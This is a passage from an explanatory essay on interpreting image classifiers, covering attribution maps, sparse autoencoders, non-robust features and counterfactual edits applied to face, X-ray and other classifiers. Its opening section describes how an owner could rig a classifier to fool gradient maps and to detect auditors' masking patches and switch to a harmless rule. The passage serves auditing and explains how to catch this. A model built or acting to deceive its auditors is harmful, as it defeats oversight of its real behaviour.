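Explanations can also be made misleading on purpose. In their 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues mention two earlier groups that showed how to manipulate heat maps, and Cardozo and colleagues cite work on training models to conceal unfairness from several explanation methods at once.

A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a program always blacks out one corner of a photograph, so that the corner pixel c is 0 in every picture. A classifier scores photographs by x, the darkness of the skin. Its owner changes the formula to

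x + 100c

Every real photograph gets the same score as before, but the slope for the corner is now 100, while the slope for the skin is still 1. A map of plain gradients is therefore bright at the corner and dark on the face. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give the corner zero, because the corner doesn't differ from the baseline. With a white baseline, they give it −100.

The same trick can defeat masking. A classifier could learn to detect the grey squares that auditors use and switch to a harmless rule whenever one is present. Both versions of the trick work because the inputs used to produce the explanation differ from the photographs the classifier is given in practice. An auditor who runs the classifier on realistic edited faces, or on real pairs of photographs, is therefore harder to deceive than one who accepts a map from the owner. A company that needs approval for a product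 might have a reason to disguise its classifier, though the academics who built the face classifiers had no obvious reason to do so.

### Equally good models with different features

Even a faithful attribution map describes only one classifier, and others may do the same task differently. Suppose camera height h and apparent chin size s are equal in every training photograph. The readouts h, s and (h + s)/2 then make identical predictions on those photographs, but on a new photograph with h = 1 and s = 0, they return 1, 0 and ½. A faithful attribution would credit camera height for the first readout, chin size for the second, and both for the third.

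A researcher may end up with one of these readouts rather than another for reasons unrelated to faces. LASSO penalizes the sum of absolute weights, which is 1 for all three, so it doesn't favor any of them. Another common penalty, the sum of squared weights, is 1, 1 and ½, so it selects the readout that uses both features. In real data the two features would not match perfectly, but if they were close, chance variation in the sample could determine which one got the larger weight.

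Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) turns it into a theorem about rankings of features. A ranking is faithful if it follows the order in which the model actually relies on the features, stable if equally good models get the same ranking, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. ("Complete" means something different here from the adding-up property in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.)

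The proof takes four lines. Suppose two equally good models exist, one relying more on the camera and the other more on the chin. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. A faithful ranking puts the camera first for one model and the chin first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so no ranking can have all three properties. The paper includes a version of the proof checked by Lean, a program that verifies mathematics step by step.

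The paper also shows that the possible compromises fall into two families, one of which combines many models. Combining the camera and chin models would produce a tie between the two features. A researcher who explains a single model can still rank them, but the order may change after retraining.

Which compromise is better depends on why someone is asking. If a police force used a classifier, people scored by it would need to know what that classifier relied on. Kosinski asked more broadly what in a face photograph is related to politics, and one classifier can't answer that. The Danish network for men seemed to use collars, but retraining on pictures without them lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. A perfect account of the first network could therefore have missed cues that the second one used.

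Even a region that every good model uses may contain no information about the label. Suppose a classifier needs to know how light someone's skin is. It can subtract the brightness of the background to cancel the room lighting on the face, much as the probe for head turn cancelled the lighting in the descriptor:

score = (skin + lighting) − lighting = skin

If skin is 0.3 and lighting 0.5, integrated gradients with a black baseline assign 0.8 to the face and −0.5 to the background. These attributions correctly describe the calculation, but someone who used them to understand the task would conclude that backgrounds differ between the two groups of people, which need not be true.

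Madsen and colleagues, who include the lead author of both papers on failures of heat maps, now argue against explaining models only after training. Their company, Guide Labs, built the language model Steerling-8B with a layer for about 33,000 named concepts, whose contributions to the output can be measured exactly. They report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar models trained with two to 16 times as much computation. These are the company's own figures, and they are for a text model rather than an image classifier.

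A face classifier built this way would need training photographs labelled with thousands of visual concepts. It would also need a separate channel, like the one in Steerling-8B, for information that the named concepts don't capture. Researchers could then measure exactly how much of a political prediction went through that channel, but the features in it would still have no names.

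## Can the representation be split into parts that have names?

Guide Labs gave its language model named concepts during training. The networks in the face studies were trained without them, so researchers can only name the parts of a descriptor afterwards. They can choose a concept and look for it in the descriptor, or let a program split the descriptor into parts and then work out what each part responds to.

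### Starting with a concept

A concept activation vector is a direction in a representation that stands for a concept somebody has chosen. For smiling, a researcher collects photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, computes their descriptors and fits a linear probe to separate the two sets. The probe's weights, usually scaled to a length of one, are the vector v. For a photograph with the descriptor z, the sensitivity of a classifier's score f to smiling is the directional derivative

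S(z) = lim(ε→0) [f(z + εv) − f(z)] / ε = ∇f(z)·v

where ∇f(z) lists the slopes of the score, one for each number in the descriptor. If S is 0.3, moving the descriptor by 0.01 along v raises the score by about 0.003. TCAV, the method that helped people reject a faulty dog classifier, reports the share of a class's pictures for which S is positive.

That share is of little use for Kosinski's classifier. The slope of a logistic regression along v is

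S(z) = f(z) (1 − f(z)) (w·v)

The first two factors are positive for every photograph, so S always has the same sign as w·v. TCAV would so return 100% or 0% for almost any concept, however small its effect. The size of w·v is more informative, especially when compared with its size for random directions.

Faults in the probe also affect the vector. In the earlier example with head turn and lighting, w·v would wrongly suggest that the lighting readout uses head turn. Using the difference between the groups' average descriptors as the vector avoids this mistake in that example.

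Even with a better vector, researchers can only test for concepts they have already thought of. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, notes that the relevant cues may be local, entangled with others, specific to one dataset, or too numerous to list in advance. For example, a researcher who tested the Danish network only for smiles, glasses and head tilt would have learned nothing about collars.

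### Starting with the descriptor

A sparse autoencoder splits the descriptor without a list of concepts. Its encoder turns the descriptor z into a longer list of activations a, most of which should be zero:

a = max(0, E(z − b) + c)

Here E is a table of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. The decoder then rebuilds the descriptor from learned directions d₁ to dₘ, each multiplied by its activation:

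ẑ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

loss = |z − ẑ|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt descriptor. The second penalises activations, and λ sets how strongly. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the largest few activations. There are usually many more directions than numbers in the representation. Chiaburu and colleagues used 12,288 directions for representations of 384 or 768 numbers.

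The two-number descriptor from the discussion of superposition shows what this loss rewards. Glasses had the direction (1, 0), beards (−0.5, 0.87) and hats (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has learned exactly these three directions and also uses them as its encoder weights, with zero offsets and λ = 0.1. A man with glasses and a beard has the descriptor (0.5, 0.87). The encoder gives the activations 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (0.25, 0.43). The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.1, so the loss is 0.35.

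Now add a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), which points straight at men with both. Let the encoder double each weighted sum and subtract 1.

| Photograph | Three directions: activations | Loss | Four directions: activations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 |
| Beard | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.1 |
| Glasses and beard | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.35 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 |

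The second autoencoder is better by its own standard because it rebuilds every photograph in the table perfectly with one activation each. But its "glasses" direction no longer activates for a bearded man who wears glasses, so anyone who used that direction to detect glasses would miss him.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list two known failures of sparse autoencoders. Concepts that occur together can merge into one direction, and a direction for a general concept can miss some instances that more specialised directions capture. A concept can also split into several directions. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to an image generator, notes that gender may correspond to several directions, such as one for short hair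 and another for moustaches.

### Sparse autoencoders on face descriptors

Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, trained sparse autoencoders on descriptors from four face-recognition networks. (This is Leon Todorov, not the Alexander Todorov who co-wrote the essay on camera angles.) To find a direction for a phrase such as "wearing a baseball hat", they used a model that scores how well text fits a picture to pick out the best-fitting and worst-fitting faces, and compared how often each direction activated in the two groups. A direction that activated for 80% of the faces with hats and 5% of those without would get a selectivity of 0.75. They also checked that the faces that activated the direction most strongly fit the phrase.

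The next step is to steer, which means moving a descriptor along the direction and observing the effect:

z′ = (z + αd) / |z + αd|

The number α sets the strength of the change, and the division restores the descriptor's length to one. A separate network generates a face from the edited descriptor, and the text-matching model measures whether the new face fits the concept better. Todorov and colleagues use different phrases for this test than they used to select the direction. They report finding concepts that are missing from standard lists of facial attributes, and say that the edits have a negligible effect on matching identities.

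The drawn faces are weaker evidence than the edited descriptors. A drawing network whose training images show baseball hats mostly outdoors may draw a hat when the descriptor only indicates sunlight. Todorov and colleagues use two different drawing networks to reduce this risk, but both could have learned the same association. The naming step also starts from phrases that people supply, so a direction that fits none of them stays nameless. According to Todorov and colleagues, an earlier system for face recognition, FaceMINT, relied largely on people inspecting the pictures.

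The purpose of SCOUT is to edit descriptors. It doesn't explain predictions of politics or sexual orientation, and its four networks don't include the VGGFace2 network that Kosinski used. Extending the method to his readout would be simple, however, because the weighted sum splits exactly into

w·z = w·b + a₁(w·d₁) + … + aₘ(w·dₘ) + w·(z − ẑ)

Each term in the middle is one direction's contribution to one person's score. If a direction has an activation of 0.4 and w·d is 0.5, it adds 0.2. The last term is the contribution of whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Calculating these terms doesn't require drawing a face, but a list of contributions from directions 731 and 4,062 is no more readable than the original descriptor until those directions have names.

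### How a direction gets its name

The usual way to name a direction is to look at the pictures that activate it most strongly. Sharma did this for a network that recognises aircraft. He divided each picture into 49 patches, trained an autoencoder with 8,192 directions, and looked at the 50 patches that most strongly activated each of 100 directions. Several directions corresponded to recognisable parts, including cockpits, cabin windows and the struts between biplane wings.

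The names rarely fit as well as this list suggests. One direction mostly activated on rear landing gear, but sometimes on engines, and all of its top patches came from Boeing 737s. "Landing gear" is a plausible name for it but probably wrong, since no other aircraft's landing gear appears in those patches. To tell whether the direction responds to landing gear or to 737s, someone would have to compare its activation on a 737 with its wheels up and on another aircraft with its wheels down. Looking at more patches would help only if they included such cases.

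Thousands of directions are too many for people to inspect, so researchers increasingly use language models to name them. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this with models that accept both pictures and text. The first is to show the model the five pictures that activate a direction most and have it describe what they share. The second is to give the model a blank white picture, add the direction to its internal representation, and have it describe what it "sees".

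The two methods can give different names to the same direction. From the top pictures, a model named one direction "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". With steering, it described the same direction as a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. The bird was probably in the top pictures because many photographs of branches also show birds.

Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 directions on which the methods disagreed most. In InternVL3, one of the two models, showing the top pictures with heat maps produced animal names for 125 directions that steering had linked to the background. Hiding the inactive parts of the pictures cut this to 19. The 300 directions were chosen because the methods disagreed on them, so these figures don't show how common the mistake is overall.

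To compare the methods more broadly, the researchers gave each name to an image generator and measured whether the resulting pictures activated the direction more than random photographs did. The results are AUCs:

| Source of the name | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a white picture | 67.5% | 65.5% |
| Top five pictures with heat maps | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Both together | 83.8% | 83.3% |

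Top pictures gave better names than steering, and using both gave the best names. But this test can't detect the mistake with the bird. Pictures generated from "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" contain branches, so a direction for branches will activate on them and the wrong name will pass the test. A picture of a bird on bare sand would reveal the mistake.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each name as a hypothesis that needs a controlled experiment. In a face descriptor, for example, a direction named "baseball hat" could actually respond to harsh sunlight from above. Photographing a few volunteers with and without hats, indoors and outdoors, would show which one it responds to.

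### Scoring the names

Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the standard measures of an autoencoder's quality agree about how understandable its directions are. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on three image networks and three image datasets, for a total of 27 combinations.

One of their measures is a naming score adapted from work on language models. They divide each picture into 16 squares and use a program to caption each square. A language model receives the captions from five strongly activating pictures, along with the activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and proposes a name. It then uses the name to predict the activations in ten other pictures, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In one test, shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to about zero, so the score depends on what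 the pictures show.

An example in the paper shows how a wrong name can still score well. The language model labeled one direction as green vegetation, and this name scored 0.76. But among the patches the model was given, a blue and white sky had an activation of 6, the same as a green leaf and higher than a grassy field, while patches of feathers had 3. All of the photographs were of birds, so "background rather than bird" would fit these patches at least as well. The two names would predict much the same activations whenever the background was green.

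The researchers tested the score with a survey. Sixteen participants gave usable answers about two directions, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 pictures, the language model's scores correlated 0.62 with the participants' scores (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is encouraging but limited support. Both directions had obvious names, so the survey shows only that people and the model found the same pictures difficult, not whether the score distinguishes directions with names from those without.

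A second measure is the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which measures whether the pictures that activate a direction resemble one another. In the form that Chiaburu and colleagues use, it is

MS = average over all pairs of pictures of aᵢ × aⱼ × sᵢⱼ

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the direction's activations for the two pictures, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the pictures according to another network. Averaging the nine published results for each kind of autoencoder gives opposite verdicts from the two scores:

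| Kind of autoencoder | Active directions per patch, of 12,288 | Naming score | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activations | about 6,150 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| Keeps the largest activations | about 2,400 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Picks one direction at a time | 100 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

The third kind is the easiest to understand according to the naming score, but it has the worst monosemanticity score. The monosemanticity formula may explain some of this difference. A direction that is fully active for 1% of pictures, all of them identical, scores only about 0.0001, because both pictures in a pair have to activate it. A direction that is half active for every picture scores 0.05, even if the average similarity is only 0.2. The measure therefore favours directions that activate often, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to produce directions that activate rarely.

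The autoencoder in the first row uses 6,150 directions to describe a patch represented by at most 768 numbers. This hardly simplifies anything, so its low scores are weak evidence against properly sparse autoencoders.

The wider result is based on seven measures. Of their 21 pairs, only three had an absolute correlation above 0.6, and two of those had the opposite sign to the one expected from the theory behind sparse autoencoders. The measures also disagreed on whether the autoencoder had helped. In the last layer of one network, the autoencoder's directions had a higher average naming score than the network's original units (0.35 against 0.28) but lower monosemanticity (0.050 against 0.060).

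### Changing one thing in the picture

Klotz and colleagues used concepts that people had already annotated instead of generating names automatically. Their two image collections were photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as breast colour, and everyday scenes labelled for objects. They trained autoencoders with between 128 and 4,096 directions and looked for directions that activated on the pictures with a given label.

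They measured the match with the F₁ score:

F₁ = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose ten photographs show glasses, five of them on bearded men. In the example with four directions, the glasses direction would activate only for the five men without beards. It has five hits, no false alarms and five misses, so its F₁ is 0.67. If we count a photograph as a match when either the glasses direction or the combined direction activates, F₁ rises to 1. Klotz and colleagues found that groups of up to three directions consistently matched the labels better than single directions.

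A large set of directions will contain some good matches by luck, so the researchers repeated the measurement with an autoencoder whose weights were random, and again with random activations. The matches were clearly worse in both cases, so luck alone does not explain the trained autoencoders' matches. Monosemanticity, however, barely changed, and another common measure of whether neighbours in the original representation remain neighbours was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

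A direction could match a label well only because the labelled attribute occurs alongside whatever the direction actually detects. For example, if only a few species have spotted breasts, a direction for those species will match the label "spotted". To test for this, the researchers used an image generator to edit one attribute at a time, such as changing a plain breast to a spotted one while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. They checked the edits with a program and by eye. If the matches are real, directions matched to the new attribute should switch on and those matched to the old one should switch off. For everyday scenes, they removed an object, such as an umbrella, and checked whether its directions switched off.

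The trained autoencoders passed this test, while the random ones scored close to zero. But better matching did not always bring a stronger response to edits. On the bird images, the autoencoders that keep only the largest activations matched the labels better as the number of directions grew to 2,048, but their response to edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. Many of the extra matches must have tracked something that accompanied the attribute rather than the attribute itself. Klotz and colleagues recommend autoencoders of moderate size for this reason.

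All of the autoencoders also matched the labels much less well than linear probes on the original representation. A weighted sum could therefore recover much of the information about the attributes, although the autoencoders had not isolated it in a few directions.

These tests are the most convincing of the group because they check each direction's name against what happens when the named thing changes. But they cover only annotated concepts, so a direction for an unlabelled property would look like a failure.

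Other studies report more favourable results. Ferrando and colleagues found acceptable names for about 5,000 of 7,690 active directions. Steering with these directions produced much better results than steering with random vectors, which suggests that the directions carry real content. They included one for perspective and one for a blurred background that gives a sense of depth, both of which a list of objects would probably omit. The cockpits and biplane struts in Sharma's study are also easy to recognise.

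The favourable and unfavourable results partly concern different directions. Sharma chose eight varied, recognisable directions for his further experiments, whereas Chiaburu and colleagues averaged over the 200 that were most active overall. An autoencoder can contain thousands of clear directions and still have a poor average. For the political classifier, it matters whether the clear directions are the ones that contribute heavily to the score, and none of these averages measure that.

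### Two runs, two sets of parts

The parts a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the random weights it starts with. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data from the same language model, changing only these initial weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 directions, only 30% were shared between runs. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on activations shared more directions between runs than those that keep only the largest activations.

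Paulo and Belrose conclude that the directions are a useful way to divide up a representation, but shouldn't be taken for a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. Two runs can differ without either being wrong. For example, one could learn separate directions for glasses and beards, and the other could add a direction for men who have both. Both would describe the same descriptors, with somewhat different errors.

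The 30% figure comes from a language model, and face descriptors may be more or less stable. Someone explaining Kosinski's readout could train ten autoencoders and give most weight to directions that appear in nearly all of them. If the largest contribution came from "eyebrow shape" in one run and "light from above" in another, neither name would be a finding about politics.

### What is left over

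An autoencoder can rebuild descriptors well and still lose the information that matters. Chiaburu and colleagues' autoencoders left between 1% and 11% of the variation in the representations unexplained. In the face-recognition network that Parde and colleagues studied, viewpoint and gender each accounted for less than 0.5% of a typical unit's variation, yet linear readouts recovered both well from the full descriptor. An autoencoder that lost 1% of the variation in that network could lose both entirely.

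The loss function weights all variation alike, so the rebuilt descriptors may lose information that predicts politics. One can check this by running the readout on them. If its AUC fell from 73% to 65%, for example, a good part of the political information would be in the error term, which the named directions do not capture. Sharma made a similar comparison by running the aircraft classifier on rebuilt representations before removing any direction.

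The split also leaves some directions without a usable name. In Ferrando and colleagues' study, about a third of the active directions failed the quality filter. Some of these may respond to several unrelated things, and others to a single property that the language model couldn't describe. A low score doesn't distinguish these cases.

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out when one unit of a sparse autoencoder can separate a concept from everything else. The smallest convex region around the concept's examples must share no points with the smallest convex region around all the other examples. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

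Suppose a representation records head turn as an angle, and "facing the camera" means between −10 and 10 degrees. Other heads lie on both sides of this range, so one unit with a single threshold can't separate the two groups. Two units can, if one activates above −10 degrees, the other activates below 10, and we require both. But no combination of units that must all be active can identify "turned away", because it includes −40 and 40 degrees but not the zero between them. A rule that accepts either of two units, as in the matching by Klotz and colleagues, would work. Kosinski observed that liberals face the camera more directly, so a property that helps predict political orientation could well be split between two units, with neither predicting much alone.

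Circular properties cause similar trouble. Costa and Tolooshams mention the days of the week and the months, which language models can arrange in a ring. The direction from which light falls on a face is also circular. If a network stored it as a point on a circle, a sparse autoencoder might cut the circle into arcs, assigning one of its directions to light from the upper left and another to light from the left. Each arc would have a reasonable name, but the list of names would have no entry for the direction of light as a whole.

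Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for concepts that form a coherent whole but have no name. Zhang and colleagues help make sense of this by treating the set of inputs that activate a unit as a concept in its own right. On this view, whether a unit seems to mix several things depends on people's vocabulary. For example, a direction for men with both glasses and a beard looks like a mixture, but it would look simple if we had one word for the combination.

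A new word is useful only if it refers to the same thing for different people and in different pictures. The 30% overlap between runs suggests that many of the directions would be missing from a second autoencoder trained on the same network. Even if a direction did recur, whoever named it would still have to get other people to recognise the property in photographs they hadn't seen before.

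## Can a feature be shown or taught when it cannot be named?

People can learn to recognise a property they have no word for, but only if they can see it. A classifier can succeed using a property that nobody can see, such as the faint trace a camera leaves in its images.

In an invented set of cat and dog photographs, each 100 by 100 pixels, a camera fault lays a fine checkerboard over every image. In cat pictures, the fault makes the white squares one grey level brighter and the black squares one level darker, on a scale from 0 to 255. In dog pictures, it does the reverse. If brightness otherwise varies by about 50 levels from pixel to pixel, a classifier that looks at one pixel is right 50.8% of the time. A classifier that averages all 10,000 pixels, counting the black squares negatively, reduces the random variation to 50/√10,000, or half a level. The pattern is then twice as large as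 the variation, so the classifier is right about 98% of the time.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a pattern like this useful but non-robust. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the feature's value, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

useful: average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

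robust: average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

where δ is any change to the picture that is small enough to be allowed. The first average is 0.89 for the checkerboard. Changing each pixel by two levels turns the cats' pattern into the dogs' and lowers the average to −0.89, and nobody would notice the difference. The same small changes can't turn a cat's ears into a dog's.

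Ilyas and colleagues tested whether ordinary pictures contain such patterns. For each picture in a standard training set of small pictures in ten classes, they chose another class at random, altered the pixels very slightly until a normal network assigned the picture to that class, and relabelled it to match. A slightly altered picture of a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". To a person, the new set looks mislabelled. Yet a second network trained only on this set classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing.

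In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so that every dog was labeled "cat" and every cat was labeled, for example, "ship". A network that learned the visible shapes would label real cats as ships. The second network still classified 43.7% of images correctly, so it must have learned mostly from the invisible changes. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

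Later work qualifies this. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw altered pictures and guessed which labels a computer had given them. Their guesses were well above chance for most of the pictures, so some of these patterns are faintly visible. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some alterations use no pattern in the data and fool a network by exploiting a flaw specific to one set of weights. So an invisible change that reverses a face classifier's prediction doesn't show that the classifier uses an invisible property of faces. To show that, someone would have to relabel the altered faces, train a new network on them and test it on ordinary photographs.

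### Race in X-rays

Networks can predict patients' race from chest X-rays, although radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in these images. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported to the hospital. Across three collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 95% and 99%, and between 96% and 98% when they tested each network on another collection. As with the face descriptors, the information was also present in networks trained for other purposes. A new readout on a network trained to detect disease identified Black patients with an AUC of 86%.

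The researchers then checked the obvious explanations by predicting race from other information about the patients:

| Information | AUC without the image | AUC with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 55% | 98% |
| Diagnoses | 61% at most | 97% |
| Breast density | 54% | 84% or 91% |
| Breast density and age | 61% | 84% or 91% |

The paper gives two different figures for mammograms. On the squared scale used above for Kosinski's results, the diagnoses could account for about 2% of the network's separation and body-mass index for less than 1%. Bone density differs on average between Black and white patients, so the researchers also clipped the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, and trained new networks. These still had an AUC of 96% in one collection and 94% in another.

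These tests rule out each explanation as a main cause, but the measurements are coarse. Body-mass index doesn't record where a person carries weight, and clipping bright pixels leaves the outlines of the bones. Banerjee and colleagues concede that many such factors could act together.

They next looked for the part or scale of the image that carried the information. A low-pass filter blurs an image by removing fine detail, while a high-pass filter removes the broad areas of light and dark and leaves edges and texture. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the blurring became obvious, and those trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Networks still did better than chance when the images were shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

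The researchers could not locate the feature either. They divided each X-ray into nine squares and blacked out one before training. The AUC for white patients was 90% or 91% whichever square was missing. When they kept only one square, the AUC ranged from 60% for the middle of the bottom row to 87–88% for the top row. In a separate test, they covered the regions that Grad-CAM marked as important and ran the original network again, and its AUC stayed above 86%.

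Most of these experiments used newly trained networks, so they don't show what the original network used, and neither do the replications with dating photographs. Blurring the test images without retraining lowered the AUC to between 64% and 72%. The original network may have depended on fine detail even though coarse detail would have been enough, or the blurred images may only have been unfamiliar to it.

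Heat maps help little with such a spread-out property. Filtering isn't much better, because the doctor sees even less in the filtered image than in the original, although the network still classifies it correctly.

### Changing the picture until the score moves

A counterfactual image may be more useful. It is a copy of an image, altered to change the classifier's output and as little else as possible. Researchers made earlier examples by editing a named feature, such as make-up. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, a system that searches for the edits itself, so that people can name the features after looking at the results.

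StylEx starts with an image generator that learns to redraw photographs. An encoder turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the generator receives this list together with the classifier's output and draws the picture again. Training rewards pictures that look real and resemble the original. It also adds a penalty if the classifier gives the redrawn picture a different output:

penalty = sum over the classes of p′ · log(p′/p)

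where p is the classifier's probability for the original and p′ its probability for the copy. Suppose the classifier is 90% sure that a leaf is diseased. If it is 88% sure about the copy, the penalty is 0.002. If the generator has left out the small brown spots and the classifier is only 50% sure, the penalty is 0.51. The generator therefore has to learn to draw whatever the classifier responds to, even if it covers only a few pixels.

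The second step is to search the thousands of numbers that control how the generator draws. Changing one of them often alters a single aspect of the picture, such as the size of a cat's pupils. A program raises and lowers each number in many pictures, runs the classifier on the results and records how much the score changes. It picks the number with the largest average effect, sets aside the pictures whose scores changed enough, and repeats the search on the rest.

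The invented gym classifier shows what this achieves. Take three people whom it labels non-members, and suppose that three of the generator's numbers raise their scores as follows:

| | Number 12 | Number 87 | Number 301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The program first picks number 12, which is enough to explain Anna and Ben. Only Carla is left, so it then picks number 301, although number 87 had a larger average effect. This method gives a short list that covers different kinds of pictures, but it can leave out something that matters, as it does here with number 87.

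The third step is to show people the edits. In one test, participants saw two animations of the same change, then picked which of two further animations showed it again. They were right 96% of the time for a classifier of apparent gender, 98% for apparent age, 93% for cats and dogs and 92% for diseased leaves. Guessing would give 50%. The task doesn't require naming the change, so these results are direct evidence that people can recognise a feature they have only been shown. Other participants described each change in one to four words. For the change with the largest effect on apparent age, all of them used the word "glasses".

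The system's designers also measured how often they could reverse a classifier's decision with at most ten of these changes:

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator tied to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Apparent age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Diseased leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Diabetic swelling of the retina | 0% | 100% |

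Tying the generator to the classifier mattered for retinal images. The ordinary generator produced only healthy eyes, so no edit could add signs of the disease. For faces the tie made almost no difference, perhaps because an ordinary generator already has controls for glasses, beards and wrinkles. It might matter more if StylEx were applied to the political classifier, because the features sought would be subtler.

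The search discards a number if raising it and lowering it both increase the average score, because the effect then has no consistent direction. This rule could exclude head turn, one of the few features already linked to politics. Liberals face the camera more directly than conservatives, so turning a liberal's head to either side might make the classifier rate the face as more conservative.

StylEx improves on average faces, such as those that suggested lower-face size to Kosinski and colleagues, because an average mixes all the differences between two groups into one picture. A follow-up by Lang and colleagues (2024) applied StylEx to photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye, and to chest X-rays. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a short review, describes the aim of this work as producing hypotheses about how visible features relate to disease and demographic traits.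 The method isn't designed to show causation, and the review notes that social and cultural factors can complicate the results, so experts from several fields have to interpret them.

### Whose associations does the picture show?

The main danger with generated pictures is that they may show the generator's associations rather than the classifier's. An experiment with commercial image models shows how strong these associations can be.

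In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave 1,002 artificial faces to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini. They asked the models to make each person "look" Hispanic, Black, white or Asian, and also gay or straight. In a trial run the models had added rainbow pins and romantic partners, so the researchers forbade flags, symbols and extra people. Gemini complied with more than 99% of the requests, and OpenAI's model with between 70% and 83%, depending on where the faces came from. But both models consistently refused to say whether a person in a single picture was gay, on the grounds that appearance doesn't reveal it.

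The researchers then trained other classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right 83% to 84% of the time for Gemini's pictures and 87% to 88% for those from OpenAI's model. As a control, the researchers split pictures made with the same request into two groups, and the classifiers were right only 50% to 53% of the time. Gemini and OpenAI's model must therefore have changed the two sets of faces in systematically different ways.

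Datta and colleagues used integrated gradients to locate the differences. Hair received 49% of the attribution for faces that looked female and 22% to 27% for those that looked male. This fits an old stereotype about lesbians and short hair, but the researchers summed the attributions over whole regions, so a region also gets a larger share by covering more of the picture. Clearer evidence of stereotypes comes from a second task, in which the models wrote character sketches of the people in the altered pictures without being told about the earlier request. The models mentioned jobs in fashion and theatre more often for the "gay" pictures and sports such as soccer more often for the "straight" ones.

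The original faces were computer-generated, so the edits can't have revealed a real person's orientation. The edits reflect what the models associate with the two words. In *AI models alter faces*, an article for general readers, KhudaBukhsh writes that it isn't clear where these stereotypes come from.

A researcher who wants to explain the classifier that Yilun Wang and Kosinski trained on dating-site pictures might ask one of these models to make a straight man's photograph look gay. The model might give the man a neater haircut, smoother skin and softer light. The classifier had no part in making this new picture, though the picture may well seem like a good explanation because it matches what viewers already expect. Running the classifier on it would help, but if the score rose, the softer light alone might be responsible.

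StylEx is better protected because its search uses the classifier's scores, not the words "gay" or "straight". But an edit can still change two things at once, as the make-up edits of Denton and colleagues did, and people may then name the one the classifier ignores.

Another risk is that the penalty tying the generator to the classifier rewards the generator for reproducing the classifier's output by any means, including a faint pattern like the checkerboard. An edit could then add visible glasses along with an imperceptible pattern that causes most of the change in the classifier's output. Testing the classifier on real photographs of volunteers with and without glasses would expose this.

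*Explaining in Style* warns that the edits show what changes a classifier's output, which may reflect a bias from its training rather than a real difference between the classes. Checking whether the difference is real requires measurements on new, unedited images.

### Men's and women's retinas

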